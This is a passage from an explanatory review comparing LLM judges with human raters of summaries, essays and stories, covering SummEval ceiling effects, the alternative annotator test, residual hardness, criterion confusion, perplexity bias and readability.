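| Relevance | 22% | 0% | 10% | 95% |

The experts gave nearly nine in ten summaries the top score of 5 for consistency and for fluency. This ceiling effect means the scale can't separate good summaries from excellent ones.

A judge's correlation with the truth depends partly on how many of the summaries are faulty. A hypothetical judge of factual consistency catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faultless ones. If 50 of 100 summaries are faulty, it flags 40 of those and 5 of the others, and its correlation with the truth is 0.70. If only 10 are faulty, it flags 8 of those and 9 of the others, and the correlation falls to 0.56, although its error rates are the same.

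The correlation is also less stable in the lopsided set. If the judge misses two more faulty summaries, its correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.42 in that set, but only from 0.70 to 0.67 in the balanced one. A few summaries can therefore determine which of two judges looks better on consistency or fluency.

A ceiling on scores may also help explain why Shen and colleagues found that the models agreed less with the experts on summaries from better systems. Better systems get top marks on more of their summaries, which leaves fewer differences to rank. Good summaries are probably also harder to tell apart. When it gave its reason first, GPT-3.5 picked the same winner as the experts in 89% of all 66 pairs of systems, but in only 64% of the 11 closest pairs.

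### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to decide whether a model could replace one of several human raters. It leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether that expert's scores or the model's are closer to the remaining experts' scores.

For example, suppose three experts give a summary 2, 3 and 5 for coherence, and the model gives it a 3. The researchers first leave out the expert who gave a 5, and the model's 3 is much closer than that 5 to the remaining scores, 2 and 3. They then leave out the expert who gave a 2, and the model's 3 is closer than that 2 to the remaining scores, 3 and 5. When they leave out the third expert, the result is a tie, because that expert and the model gave the same score. The model has two wins and a tie, and a tie counts in favour of both sides.

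Over all the summaries, the researchers calculate how often the model is at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert is, and how often the expert is at least as close as the model. Because experts are expensive, the test adds a margin to the model's percentage, which was 20 percentage points on SummEval. A model that is at least as close 70% of the time therefore beats an expert who is at least as close 80% of the time, provided there are enough summaries to rule out chance. A model passes if it beats at least half of the experts, which here means two out of three.

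Calderon and colleagues tested six models. The table includes detailed results for GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, the model with the most unusual scores. The correlations are Pearson, which resemble rank correlations but use the scores themselves.

| Criterion | Models that passed (out of 6) | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: at least as close as an expert | Mistral 7B: correlation | Mistral 7B: at least as close as an expert |
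|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5 | 0.47 | 75% | 0.17 | 58% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.62 | 44% | 0.10 | 87% |
| Fluency | 0 | 0.43 | 21% | 0.16 | 48% |
| Relevance | 3 | 0.37 | 50% | 0.16 | 56% |

The correlations and the test lead to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4o or Mistral is the better judge of consistency. GPT-4o had its highest correlation on consistency, far above Mistral's, which was close to zero. But GPT-4o failed the test on consistency, and Mistral was the only model that passed.

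The ceiling explains this result. When all three experts give a faultless summary a 5 and GPT-4o gives it a 4, GPT-4o loses the comparison with each of them. It gave 44% of the summaries a 4 for consistency, a score the experts hardly ever agreed on. Mistral gave almost everything a 5, so it usually matched the experts without having to recognise any errors. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass.

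They suggest weighting each summary in inverse proportion to how common its score is among the experts, so that a model could no longer pass by giving every summary full marks. On consistency, a summary with a 5, which 89% received, would get a weight of 1.1, and a summary with a 2, which 7% received, would get a weight of 14.

The good results on coherence also need some caution, because the experts disagree more there. A model that sticks to the middle of the scale will often be closer to two of them than the third is, as in the example above. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge who always gave the experts' average score would do perfectly on this test. They also recommend a smaller handicap when the human raters agree poorly, but they used the same 20-point handicap for all four SummEval criteria.

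Some of the models' failures came from using the scale differently from the experts. When the researchers put four summaries with the experts' scores into the prompt, the models gave many more 5s for consistency and fluency. In samples of 100 ratings drawn from all four criteria, GPT-4o mini beat none of the experts without examples and an average of 77% of them with examples. Its correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.60. The four examples could easily show it that a faultless summary gets a 5, but they are unlikely to have taught it much about recognising factual errors.

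### Which scores are hard to predict

Cong and colleagues looked for the summaries that people and models each scored erratically, rather than measuring how well models agree with people. They found that people and models had trouble with different summaries.

They used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing that separates the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of whoever marked it. For any two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model assumes that

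log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where P(c) is the probability that the rater gives the score c. θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ reflects how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, the rater a strictness of 0.5, the criterion a difficulty of −0.2 and the step a difficulty of 0. The right-hand side is then 0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2, so the rater is twice as likely to give the higher of the two scores as the lower.

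The researchers fitted one such model to the scores of SummEval's eight human raters and another to those of the 17 LLM judges. Each model gives an expected score for every rater, summary and criterion. Cong and colleagues define residual hardness as the average distance between the actual and expected scores. If the expected scores of three raters are 4.5, 4.0 and 3.6, and they actually give 5, 4 and 2, the distances are 0.5, 0 and 1.6, and the residual hardness is their average, 0.7.

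They then called a case "hard" for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. Each case is one summary judged on one criterion, which gives 6,400 cases.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |

These results seem to contradict the idea that models are better at checking facts and people are better at judging writing. The models' scores were most erratic for consistency, while people's were most erratic for coherence. How hard a summary was for the models to judge had almost no correlation with how hard it was for people (0.089), although the two groups' estimates of the summaries' overall quality were moderately correlated (0.371).

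The pattern held in several checks. It remained without the weakest models, the smallest of which had only 0.8 billion parameters. When Cong and colleagues restricted the comparison to the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, while the correlation for hardness was still only 0.092. The gap on consistency grew slightly, from 24 to 26 percentage points. Leaving out raters whose scores fitted the model badly reduced the gap to 18 points, and fitting one model to people and LLMs together gave the same overall pattern.

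The definition of "hard" is a bigger problem than the choice of raters. Because the researchers split each group's cases at its own median, about half the cases are hard for each group, however good its judges are. The 74.7% therefore means that models' consistency scores are usually less predictable than their scores in general, not that three quarters of them are wrong. If models are unusually unpredictable on one criterion, they must look more predictable on the others.

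A case can also count as hard when every rater is right. The Rasch model gives each summary one quality value for all four criteria. Summary A, the invented summary with the wrong closure length, is excellent except for that error, so the model would predict a high consistency score. If every judge noticed the error and gave the summary a 2 for consistency, the case would count as hard despite their agreement, because 2 is well below the predicted score.

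Cong and colleagues acknowledge that residual hardness can reflect a poor fit as well as disagreement, and they checked how closely it tracks disagreement. On consistency, the correlation between hardness and rater agreement was −0.87 for people and −0.62 for models, counting near misses as partial agreement. Hardness therefore mainly reflects disagreement for people, but less so for models.

The researchers also tried to predict, with a simple classifier, which cases would be easy for people but hard for models. These were 1,494 cases, or 23% of the total. The classifier used the words of the article and summary, their lengths, the number of digits and negations, and whether the summarization system had copied its sentences from the article. Given one of these cases and one other case, both chosen at random, it picked out the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It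 did best on relevance (72%) and scored 62% to 63% on the other three criteria.

For consistency, the classifier's most useful features included the number of digits, sentences and negations and the length of the article, all of which plausibly make a summary more work to check. Its predictions were less accurate when the test articles were new to it. At this level of accuracy, the classifier could help decide which summaries a person should check, but it would miss many of them.

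### How the same ratings support opposite conclusions

SummEval's ratings appear to show that models are at their best on consistency by some measures and at their worst by others. Both can be true because correlation depends on whether a judge scores faulty summaries below faultless ones, while the alternative annotator test and residual hardness also depend on the exact score each summary gets.

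GPT-4o's consistency scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores, so it tended to put faulty summaries near the bottom. But it often missed the experts' exact score, because it gave many faultless summaries a 4 where they gave a 5. A group of models would make this worse, because each model uses the scale differently. Among the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the share of 5s for consistency ranged from 18% to 97%.

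The Rasch model adjusts for a judge's strictness but assumes it is the same on every criterion. Llama 3.1 gave 58% of summaries a 5 for consistency and 9% a 5 for fluency, and no single strictness value fits both. Cong and colleagues tried a version with a separate strictness value for each judge on each criterion. The correlation between people's and models' hardness rose only to 0.12, so uneven strictness doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Cong and colleagues didn't report whether consistency was still harder for models than for people in this version.

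Another of their results suggests that models are erratic on good summaries. Some SummEval systems copy whole sentences from the article, which leaves little room for factual errors. Across all four criteria, 39% of the cases from these systems were hard for people and 52% were hard for models. For systems that write their own sentences, the figures were 54% and 49%. If cases were hard for models mainly because errors are difficult to find, copied sentences should be easier for them, but they were slightly harder.

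Coherence may be the reverse case. The experts used the whole scale and often disagreed. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested mostly avoided the extremes, and GPT-4o gave almost all its coherence scores between 2 and 4. When judges all score near the middle, their scores are predictable whether or not they are good at recognising a well-organised text. The low hardness of coherence for models is therefore weak evidence that they judge it well.

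None of this shows whether people or models find more factual errors.

### Results from other datasets

SummEval is only one dataset. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. It contains over 70,000 items, including translations, conversations, recipes and summaries, and covers many criteria besides SummEval's four.

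No model was the best judge of every criterion. Among the criteria that people scored on a scale, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on grammatical acceptability and verbosity. Two Mixtral models had the highest correlations with human scores on both coherence and consistency, so it seems a model can be good at both judging internal quality and checking facts. All the models were poor at judging how engaging a text is, and some had negative agreement with people on whether a conversation was safe.

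These comparisons between criteria are hard to interpret because different datasets contribute to different criteria. A model may do better on one criterion because the texts were easier or the raters more careful. SummEval avoids part of this problem because the same people scored the same texts on all four criteria. There, the average correlation of the six models that answered most reliably ranged from 0.19 to 0.54. Gemini 1.5 did about equally well on all four criteria, while the results of Llama 3.1 70B varied much more.

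Where several people had rated each item, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper limit for the models by comparing single raters with the group's combined rating. On the factual-consistency dataset QAGS, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.72, against a limit of 0.74. On NewsRoom, another set of news summaries, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both had a correlation of 0.59, against a limit of 0.62. On these two datasets, the best models agreed with the group almost as well as a typical human rater did. On most of the others, they were well below the limit.

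In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on the surface of a text, as models perhaps do, but they call this speculative. Haldar and Hockenmaier found the opposite on SummEval, where the models were closer to the experts than to the crowd workers. Both findings can be true. Most JUDGE-BENCH datasets have only one kind of rater, so comparing experts with non-experts also means comparing different tasks. SummEval's crowd workers were also unusually bad at telling the criteria apart.

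### Relevance

Relevance fits the division between people and models least well. It is a source-based criterion, but GPT-4's correlation was much lower on relevance than on consistency. It was also no higher than GPT-3.5's, although GPT-4 did clearly better than GPT-3.5 on consistency and fluency. Three of the six models passed the alternative annotator test on relevance, and Cong and colleagues found relevance about equally hard for people and models.

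The experts' low agreement probably explains much of this. To score relevance, a rater has to decide which facts in the article are important, then weigh the important facts the summary leaves out against the unimportant ones it includes. SummEval's definition of relevance has no instructions for either step. Two readers of the Harwick article might disagree about whether the bus route is essential or padding.

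The meaning can easily shift, as it did in the prompts that Shen and colleagues used. They used SummEval's definition, but the multiple-choice version said only that a summary worth 5 points contained information that was all relevant to the article. By that description, a summary that read only "Buses will run along Station Road" would deserve a 5, although it leaves out the bridge closure.

In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) replaced relevance and coherence with two narrower criteria because they considered the usual definitions too vague. Completeness is the share of the article's key facts that the summary includes. Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact. An LLM receives the summary and a numbered list of key facts, then identifies which facts the summary includes and which sentences contain them. Both scores are calculated from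 these matches.

In the Harwick example, the four key facts might be that the council voted to close the bridge, that the bridge shuts on 3 June, that it stays shut for eleven weeks and that buses will run along Station Road. Summary A includes three of these, so its completeness is 75%. Both of its sentences contain a key fact, so its conciseness is 100%. Summary B also includes three key facts, so its completeness is 75%. It doesn't say what the council voted for, so the sentence "Harwick council voted on Tuesday" matches no key fact and its conciseness is also 75%.

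The new criteria don't completely separate relevance from consistency. Summary A loses a quarter of its completeness score for giving the wrong length for the closure, the same error that lowers its consistency score. But two raters who disagreed about completeness could now see which fact they disagreed about.

Song and colleagues tested the method on REALSumm, a set of 2,500 news summaries for which people had written key facts and marked which ones each summary included. They ran it with GPT-4 and compared the results with G-Eval's. The table shows Spearman correlations with scores based on the human annotations.

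| Method | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts written by people | 0.677 | 0.451 |
| Key facts written by GPT-4 | 0.546 | 0.399 |
| Word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 0.461 | 0.371 |
| G-Eval | 0.295 | 0.277 |

The comparison is unfair to G-Eval because it had no scores for completeness or conciseness, so the researchers used its coherence and relevance scores instead. They report that FineSurE also beat versions of G-Eval they had adapted to the new criteria and given the key facts.

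The difference between the first two rows is more informative. GPT-4's correlation on completeness was 0.13 lower when it had to choose the key facts itself than when people chose them and it only had to find them in the summary. So at least some of the difficulty of judging relevance is in deciding what matters, where GPT-4's choices differed from people's.

On the narrower task of finding a given fact in a summary, once people had decided which facts were important, GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Alpha, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.65 between GPT-4 and the human labels and 0.66 among REALSumm's three annotators.

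Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) use the same approach in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*. They had models summarise several videos at once to see whether the order of the videos affected the summaries. For videos of everyday activities, they measured "coverage" by having GPT-5.1 compare each summary with a human-written one and decide, sentence by sentence, whether it included the same information. The human summary replaces the list of key facts, so the judging model again doesn't have to decide what is important.

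The score still depends on how exact a match must be. One summary described workers near a concrete or plaster machine, and GPT-5.1 did not count this as covering a sentence about men making plaster. Another mentioned a pit stop or loose tyres, and GPT-5.1 did not count that as covering a sentence about changing tyres. A more lenient judge might have accepted both.

The human summaries of news videos averaged only 1.2 sentences, so Xu and colleagues considered a yes/no answer for each sentence too crude. A summary that got the place and the organisation right but left out the event would have scored nothing. They instead measured how many of the reference summary's words appeared in matching phrases, which gives partial credit but also penalises a summary for saying the same thing in different words.

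## Judging coherence, fluency and readability

Judging coherence, fluency or readability mostly means predicting how readers will react to a text, and people can do this partly by noticing their own reactions. Summary B, the invented summary with its sentences in the wrong order, begins "The closure lasts eleven weeks." A reader doesn't find out what is closing until the last sentence, and that confusion is evidence that the text is incoherent. A missing word or a wrong verb makes a reader stumble, which is evidence that the text isn't fluent. The rating instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) rely on such reactions, saying that a coherent text should feel consistent throughout and that a fluent one has no obvious grammar mistakes. They also tell raters to treat simple English as being as good as complex English.

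Readability is harder to judge this way because the rater usually isn't the intended reader. An editor who finds the Harwick article easy still has to guess how hard a twelve-year-old or someone learning English would find it.

An LLM judge receives the whole text, and often the source article too, before it produces a score. It doesn't get confused partway through the way a reader does, so it has to infer from the words that a reader would be confused. People who have just read the article, as SummEval's raters had, have a milder form of the same problem because they already know details that the summary may leave unclear.

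### Damaging one quality at a time

Correlations with human scores don't show what a judge is reacting to. A more direct test is to damage one quality of a good text and see which scores fall. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to 1,000 short texts, including summaries of news and conversations, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables.

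The researchers had GPT-4 write clean versions of the texts, because automatic rules had produced the datasets' own versions and their quality was poor. GPT-4 then damaged each text in 18 ways, following the researchers' examples. One way was to swap sentences, which in Summary A would put "It will be shut for seven weeks" before the sentence that identifies "it". GPT-3.5 scored the clean and damaged versions on 11 criteria, using a detailed definition of each criterion. For a sample of the texts, forty people judged which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With the detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

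The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, on a five-point scale.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Wrong linking words, such as "therefore" | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Needless repetition | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Unnatural word order | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
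| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 |

Coherence scores fell only slightly when a text was made less coherent. They fell almost twenty times as far when the text contradicted its source, even if it stayed just as well organised.

Some of the small drops may be reasonable. Many of the texts were short, and swapping two sentences out of three doesn't always do much harm. The annotators decided whether the damage should affect coherence, not by how much. But it is hard to see why a false statement should lower the score for coherence or fluency by nearly three points.

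GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the scores it should have lowered but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation, did worst at both. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion helped only slightly, and not reliably. The pattern persisted even when the researchers removed the criterion from the prompt, so the models seem to have applied a default standard of quality that gave heavy weight to grammar and contradictions.

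These models are now several generations old. Two studies from 2026 use the same basic method, but on evaluators other than the usual LLM judges. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) tests CHORD, an automatic metric that compares collections of texts using a language model's internal representations. An LLM made the texts less coherent in four ways and to different degrees, giving 12 conditions in all. CHORD detected the damage in 10 of them, or 11 when a model from another family did the editing, and it didn't mistake harmless paraphrases for damage. The representations of a modern language model therefore contain much information about coherence, whether or not the model uses it when asked for a score.

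*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined whether models use such information separately for each criterion. The researchers took 26 good answers from an English exam for Taiwanese university students and had an LLM damage one quality at a time, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Two trained exam raters checked the results. The researchers then compared the internal activity of 25 small models on the original and damaged versions. The average difference for grammar, for example, gave them a "grammar direction".

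Next, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity along one of these directions and measured the change in score. If a model had a separate control for grammar, pushing along the grammar direction should change the score of an essay with bad grammar more than pushing along the vocabulary direction would. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the effect. The researchers could reliably test ten comparisons, and none showed a detectable difference, even in the seven models whose scores agreed best with people's.

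In the longer essays, the directions for different criteria were at least partly distinct, so the models responded differently to different kinds of damage. But the score seemed to depend on much the same thing whichever direction the researchers pushed. This resembles what Hu and colleagues found, but the models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no training in following instructions, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of texts. The result therefore doesn't predict how current judges would do, though it is a reason to repeat the damage test on them.

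### When one score affects another

People mix up criteria too. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's general impression of something affects their scores for its particular qualities. SummEval's crowd workers showed this effect clearly, and so did GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores on the four SummEval criteria correlated with one another much more strongly than the experts' scores did.

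Students who write good sentences often organise their essays well too, so high correlations between the scores for these qualities don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore measured the correlations that remained after allowing for the quality of each essay and the strictness of each rater. These show whether a judge that gives an essay a higher grammar score than expected also tends to give it a higher organisation score than expected. A correlation of 0 means no measurable halo effect.

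On two sets of American school essays, the comparison favoured the models:

| Essay set | Two trained raters | Median of the LLM judges | Range of the LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

An earlier comparison in the same study gave the opposite result, but it compared models scoring Brazilian essays with people scoring American ones. Sunkavalli ran the fairer version only after seeing that result. The figures also depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the LLM judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right, but there is no good evidence here that LLM judges mix up criteria more than trained people do.

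The way researchers ask for scores affects the results. In Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, GPT-4 scored all four SummEval criteria in one response. Its correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last. GPT-4 predicted the later scores from text that included the earlier ones, which pulled the later scores towards the earlier ones. Sunkavalli tested a remedy, a separate request for each criterion, on six of the cheaper models. The median halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The main method in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is also to judge one criterion at a time. However, separate requests can't remove a model's default standard for quality.

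Sometimes the instructions cause the confusion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three studies that had LLMs score SummEval's summaries for fluency. Only one used SummEval's definition, another used its own, and the third gave none. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells the model to ignore relevance and factual accuracy but counts coherence as part of fluency. A judge that follows this prompt will give Summary B a lower fluency score than one that follows SummEval's definition.

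When Stureborg and colleagues withheld the source article from GPT-3.5, which should stop factual errors from affecting its fluency scores, its correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.237 to 0.212 on fluency and from 0.346 to 0.291 on coherence. Perhaps the article had helped the model recognise garbled names and missing context. The experts, who had the article in front of them, may also have let factual errors influence their scores. In that case, a judge that ignored the facts would agree with them less because it was following the definition better.

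### A preference for predictable text

Some researchers suspect that LLM judges favour text that resembles what they would write themselves. They usually measure this with perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of L words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word after reading the words before it. (Models actually work with word fragments, but the principle is the same.) Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Predictable text has low perplexity.

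Stureborg and colleagues calculated the perplexity of SummEval's summaries with GPT-3 and compared the averages for each score:

| | Score of 2 for coherence | Score of 5 for coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of summaries, scores from GPT-4 | 8.15 | 5.34 |
| Perplexity of summaries, scores from experts | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Perplexity of source articles, scores from GPT-4 | 8.32 | 6.51 |
| Perplexity of source articles, scores from experts | 7.67 | 7.63 |

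The first two rows are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Well-written text is more predictable than garbled text, and the experts' scores show a slight tendency in the same direction. If GPT-4 gives fewer summaries a 5, the ones that get it will also be more extreme in other ways. The last two rows are harder to explain, because GPT-4 gave better coherence scores to summaries of more predictable articles, while the experts' scores showed no such relationship.

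In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested whether perplexity could replace the judge's score. On criteria about how a text presents its content, such as fluency, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with human scores, while the scores from prompted models correlated at 0.44. On SummEval as a whole, the correlations were 0.41 for perplexity and 0.38 for a prompt with full scoring instructions. On a collection of conversations, however, perplexity correlated at only 0.19, against 0.43. The study has no perplexity figures for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the prompted judges.

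This doesn't show that the models based their scores on predictability. A crude measure can do as well as a judge when many of the texts are plainly faulty, as SummEval's older summaries often are. Separating the effect of predictability from that of quality requires text that is predictable but bad.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built a text generator that lists the 400 most common words and word fragments in order of frequency, then starts again. Its output is gibberish, but its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than that of 11 of the 12 trained text generators in the study. Three of the four LLM judges nevertheless ranked this generator and three similar ones below every trained generator. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, called so many pairs equally bad that its rankings meant little.

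So most of these 2026 judges weren't just measuring predictability. They may still have a milder preference for familiar phrasing when choosing between two readable texts, but a test with gibberish can't detect it. Such a preference is hard to isolate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality. For example, a model may prefer texts from its own family because they are better.

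### Where people's ratings fall short

Human ratings of fluency can be unreliable. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) rated the fluency of 100 machine-written texts to check an LLM judge. The two raters agreed on 66% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. The LLM judge matched their consensus 73% of the time.

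The model's 73% doesn't show that it is a better judge than the two people, since a consensus is usually easier to match than a single person. The two people's labels also can't show much about a model's skill, because they disagreed on one in three even though they knew the texts and the purpose of the ratings.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers divided 1,200 machine-written passages among themselves and scored them from 0 to 2. They considered it sufficient how closely they agreed with an LLM judge on fluency. Because they split up the passages, this comparison can't show whether a second person would have agreed with them more often than the model did.

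People also overlook some faults. Hu and colleagues' definition of fluency mentioned repetition, yet their annotators, like GPT-3.5, failed to penalise it. The annotators explained that repetition is common and easy to ignore. LLM judges have a related weakness, verbosity bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that all five judges it tested had this bias, although a better-known one, caused by the order in which two answers appear, has almost disappeared in 2026 judges.

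Researchers often have people rate short excerpts to save time. Franca and Tong showed nine people the first 35 words of pairs of texts and asked which was more fluent, coherent and well structured. The people rated text from two of the trained generators above real web text, while all four LLM judges put real text first. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the people were fooled.

The human ratings don't reliably show that readers preferred the best generator's text to real text. Franca and Tong turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a side rated 400 points higher should win ten times for every loss. The best generator scored 1,628 and real text 1,555, a gap that corresponds to winning about 60% of the time. But there were only 300 comparisons among 13 sources of text, or about 46 per source, which is too few to tell 60% from 50% with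 any confidence. Franca and Tong read the human ratings only as broad tiers. Also, 35 words are enough to reveal clumsy grammar but not whether a text of several hundred words stays on its subject.

In Huang, Kwak and An (2026), *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, three annotators rated the coherence of moral arguments that LLMs had written in four steps. Some arguments kept to one ethical theory, while others switched, for example, from duties to consequences. The annotators' average scores barely differed across the three groups of arguments (81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100), while an LLM's ratings differed clearly.

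The model's prompt included labels, which the people didn't have, for the ethical theory behind each step. It also set a score of 80 to 100 points for arguments that kept to one theory and 20 to 50 for those that switched. The model was therefore applying a rule about switching rather than discovering that the arguments were incoherent. The people's form also included guidance about counting switches, but they didn't apply it.

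The researchers caution that their result has two possible explanations. Readers may not notice or mind when an argument moves between ethical theories, or a single score out of 100 may be too coarse to reflect it. The three averages are even closer together than chance would normally make them, and the annotators agreed only modestly with each other. If readers don't mind, the human judges were right about coherence as SummEval defines it, and the model was measuring something else.

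### Readability and comprehension

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, with traditional formulas on five collections of texts. The table shows the absolute value of each method's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the readability labels, so it doesn't matter whether a high score means easy or hard.

| Texts | Source of the labels | LLM judge | Flesch-Kincaid reading ease | Number of difficult words |
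|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | Level that a science writer aimed for | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Literary and factual excerpts | People's choices between pairs of texts | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Explanations written by GPT-4 | School level chosen by most of three raters | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Explanations selected by people | School level | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| School science lessons and answers | Grade of the intended pupils | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

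The LLM judge did better than both alternatives on every collection, but its lead on GPT-4's explanations is less impressive than it looks. Counting the words in each explanation gave a correlation of 0.46, and the judge's correlation fell to 0.43 when the researchers added five examples to its prompt. GPT-4's explanations tended to be longer for more advanced readers, so length alone revealed much of the answer.

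The judge also scored more coarsely than its scale allowed. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 100, 81% of the scores for the school science texts were one of three numbers.

To find out what people mean by readability, two of the researchers examined the reasons raters gave for their ratings of 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. Vocabulary came up most often. Raters also mentioned helpful comparisons when they considered a text suitable for young children. When they placed a text at high school or university level, they often said that students would learn about the subject at that stage. That reason concerns the topic more than the writing, so a clear explanation of quantum mechanics might get a "graduate" label even if a fifteen-year-old could follow it.

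Belem and colleagues compared models with formulas, not with individual people, so their results don't show whether an editor would have judged readability better than Llama did. Two of the five sets of labels record the level the texts were meant for, which the writers may not have achieved. None of the labels comes from testing whether readers understood the text.

A comprehension test would provide evidence that doesn't depend on human or LLM opinions. Researchers could give some readers Summary A and others Summary B, then ask when the bridge will reopen. Readers would have to find the closure's starting date and length, then add them. If fewer readers of Summary B answer correctly, or if they take longer, Summary B is harder to understand.

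The researchers would have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Someone who understood Summary A would answer 22 July, seven weeks after 3 June, although the bridge reopens on 19 August. Marking the answers against the summary tests readability, while marking them against the original article also tests consistency.

### Stories and expert opinions

Agreement with human scores is generally lower for stories than for summaries. Murugadoss and colleagues used two collections of machine-written stories, which people had rated on qualities such as coherence and surprise. They tried a prompt that asked only for a general quality score, one that named the criterion and one that included full scoring instructions. These are the average correlations across models and criteria:

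| Texts | General quality | Criterion named | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (*Hanna*) | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Stories (*TheNextChapter*) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Detailed instructions helped more with stories, perhaps because the models' default standard of quality suits news summaries better than fiction. The averages include several small models, so stronger models may do much better.

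Researchers disagree about whether story quality should have a single score. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) argue in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* against a single benchmark of "narrative quality", and recommend separate measures for particular features, supported by narrative theory. For instance, an unreliable narrator may contradict earlier statements on purpose, and a judge that penalises every contradiction would treat this as a flaw.

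Experts can also notice differences that numerical scores don't show. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), teachers and an LLM judge evaluated lesson plans from several AI systems. The teachers' scores were inconclusive. The LLM judge's scores for the systems differed by less than 7% of the scale, and every system scored close to the maximum on several criteria. But in written comments, the teachers identified clear differences in how creative and useful the plans were.

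The researchers concluded that the LLM judge was less discerning than the teachers. But the teachers' scores were no more discerning than the model's, so the scoring guide was at least part of the problem. It would be fairer to compare the teachers' comments with an LLM's comments. The same applies to professional writers, whose most useful judgements of a story may be about why a scene fails rather than what score it deserves.

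### Trained raters against models

The most direct evidence that people are better at judging writing comes from school essays. In one part of his study, Sunkavalli had 11 models score four sets of American essays that two trained people had already scored independently. Students didn't have to draw on a source text. The table compares the typical difference between the two people's scores with the typical error of the best model on each set, in points on that set's scale. Both are root-mean-square values, which give extra weight to large differences.

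| Essay set | Between the two people | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Set 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Set 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| Set 8 | 2.74 | 2.63 |

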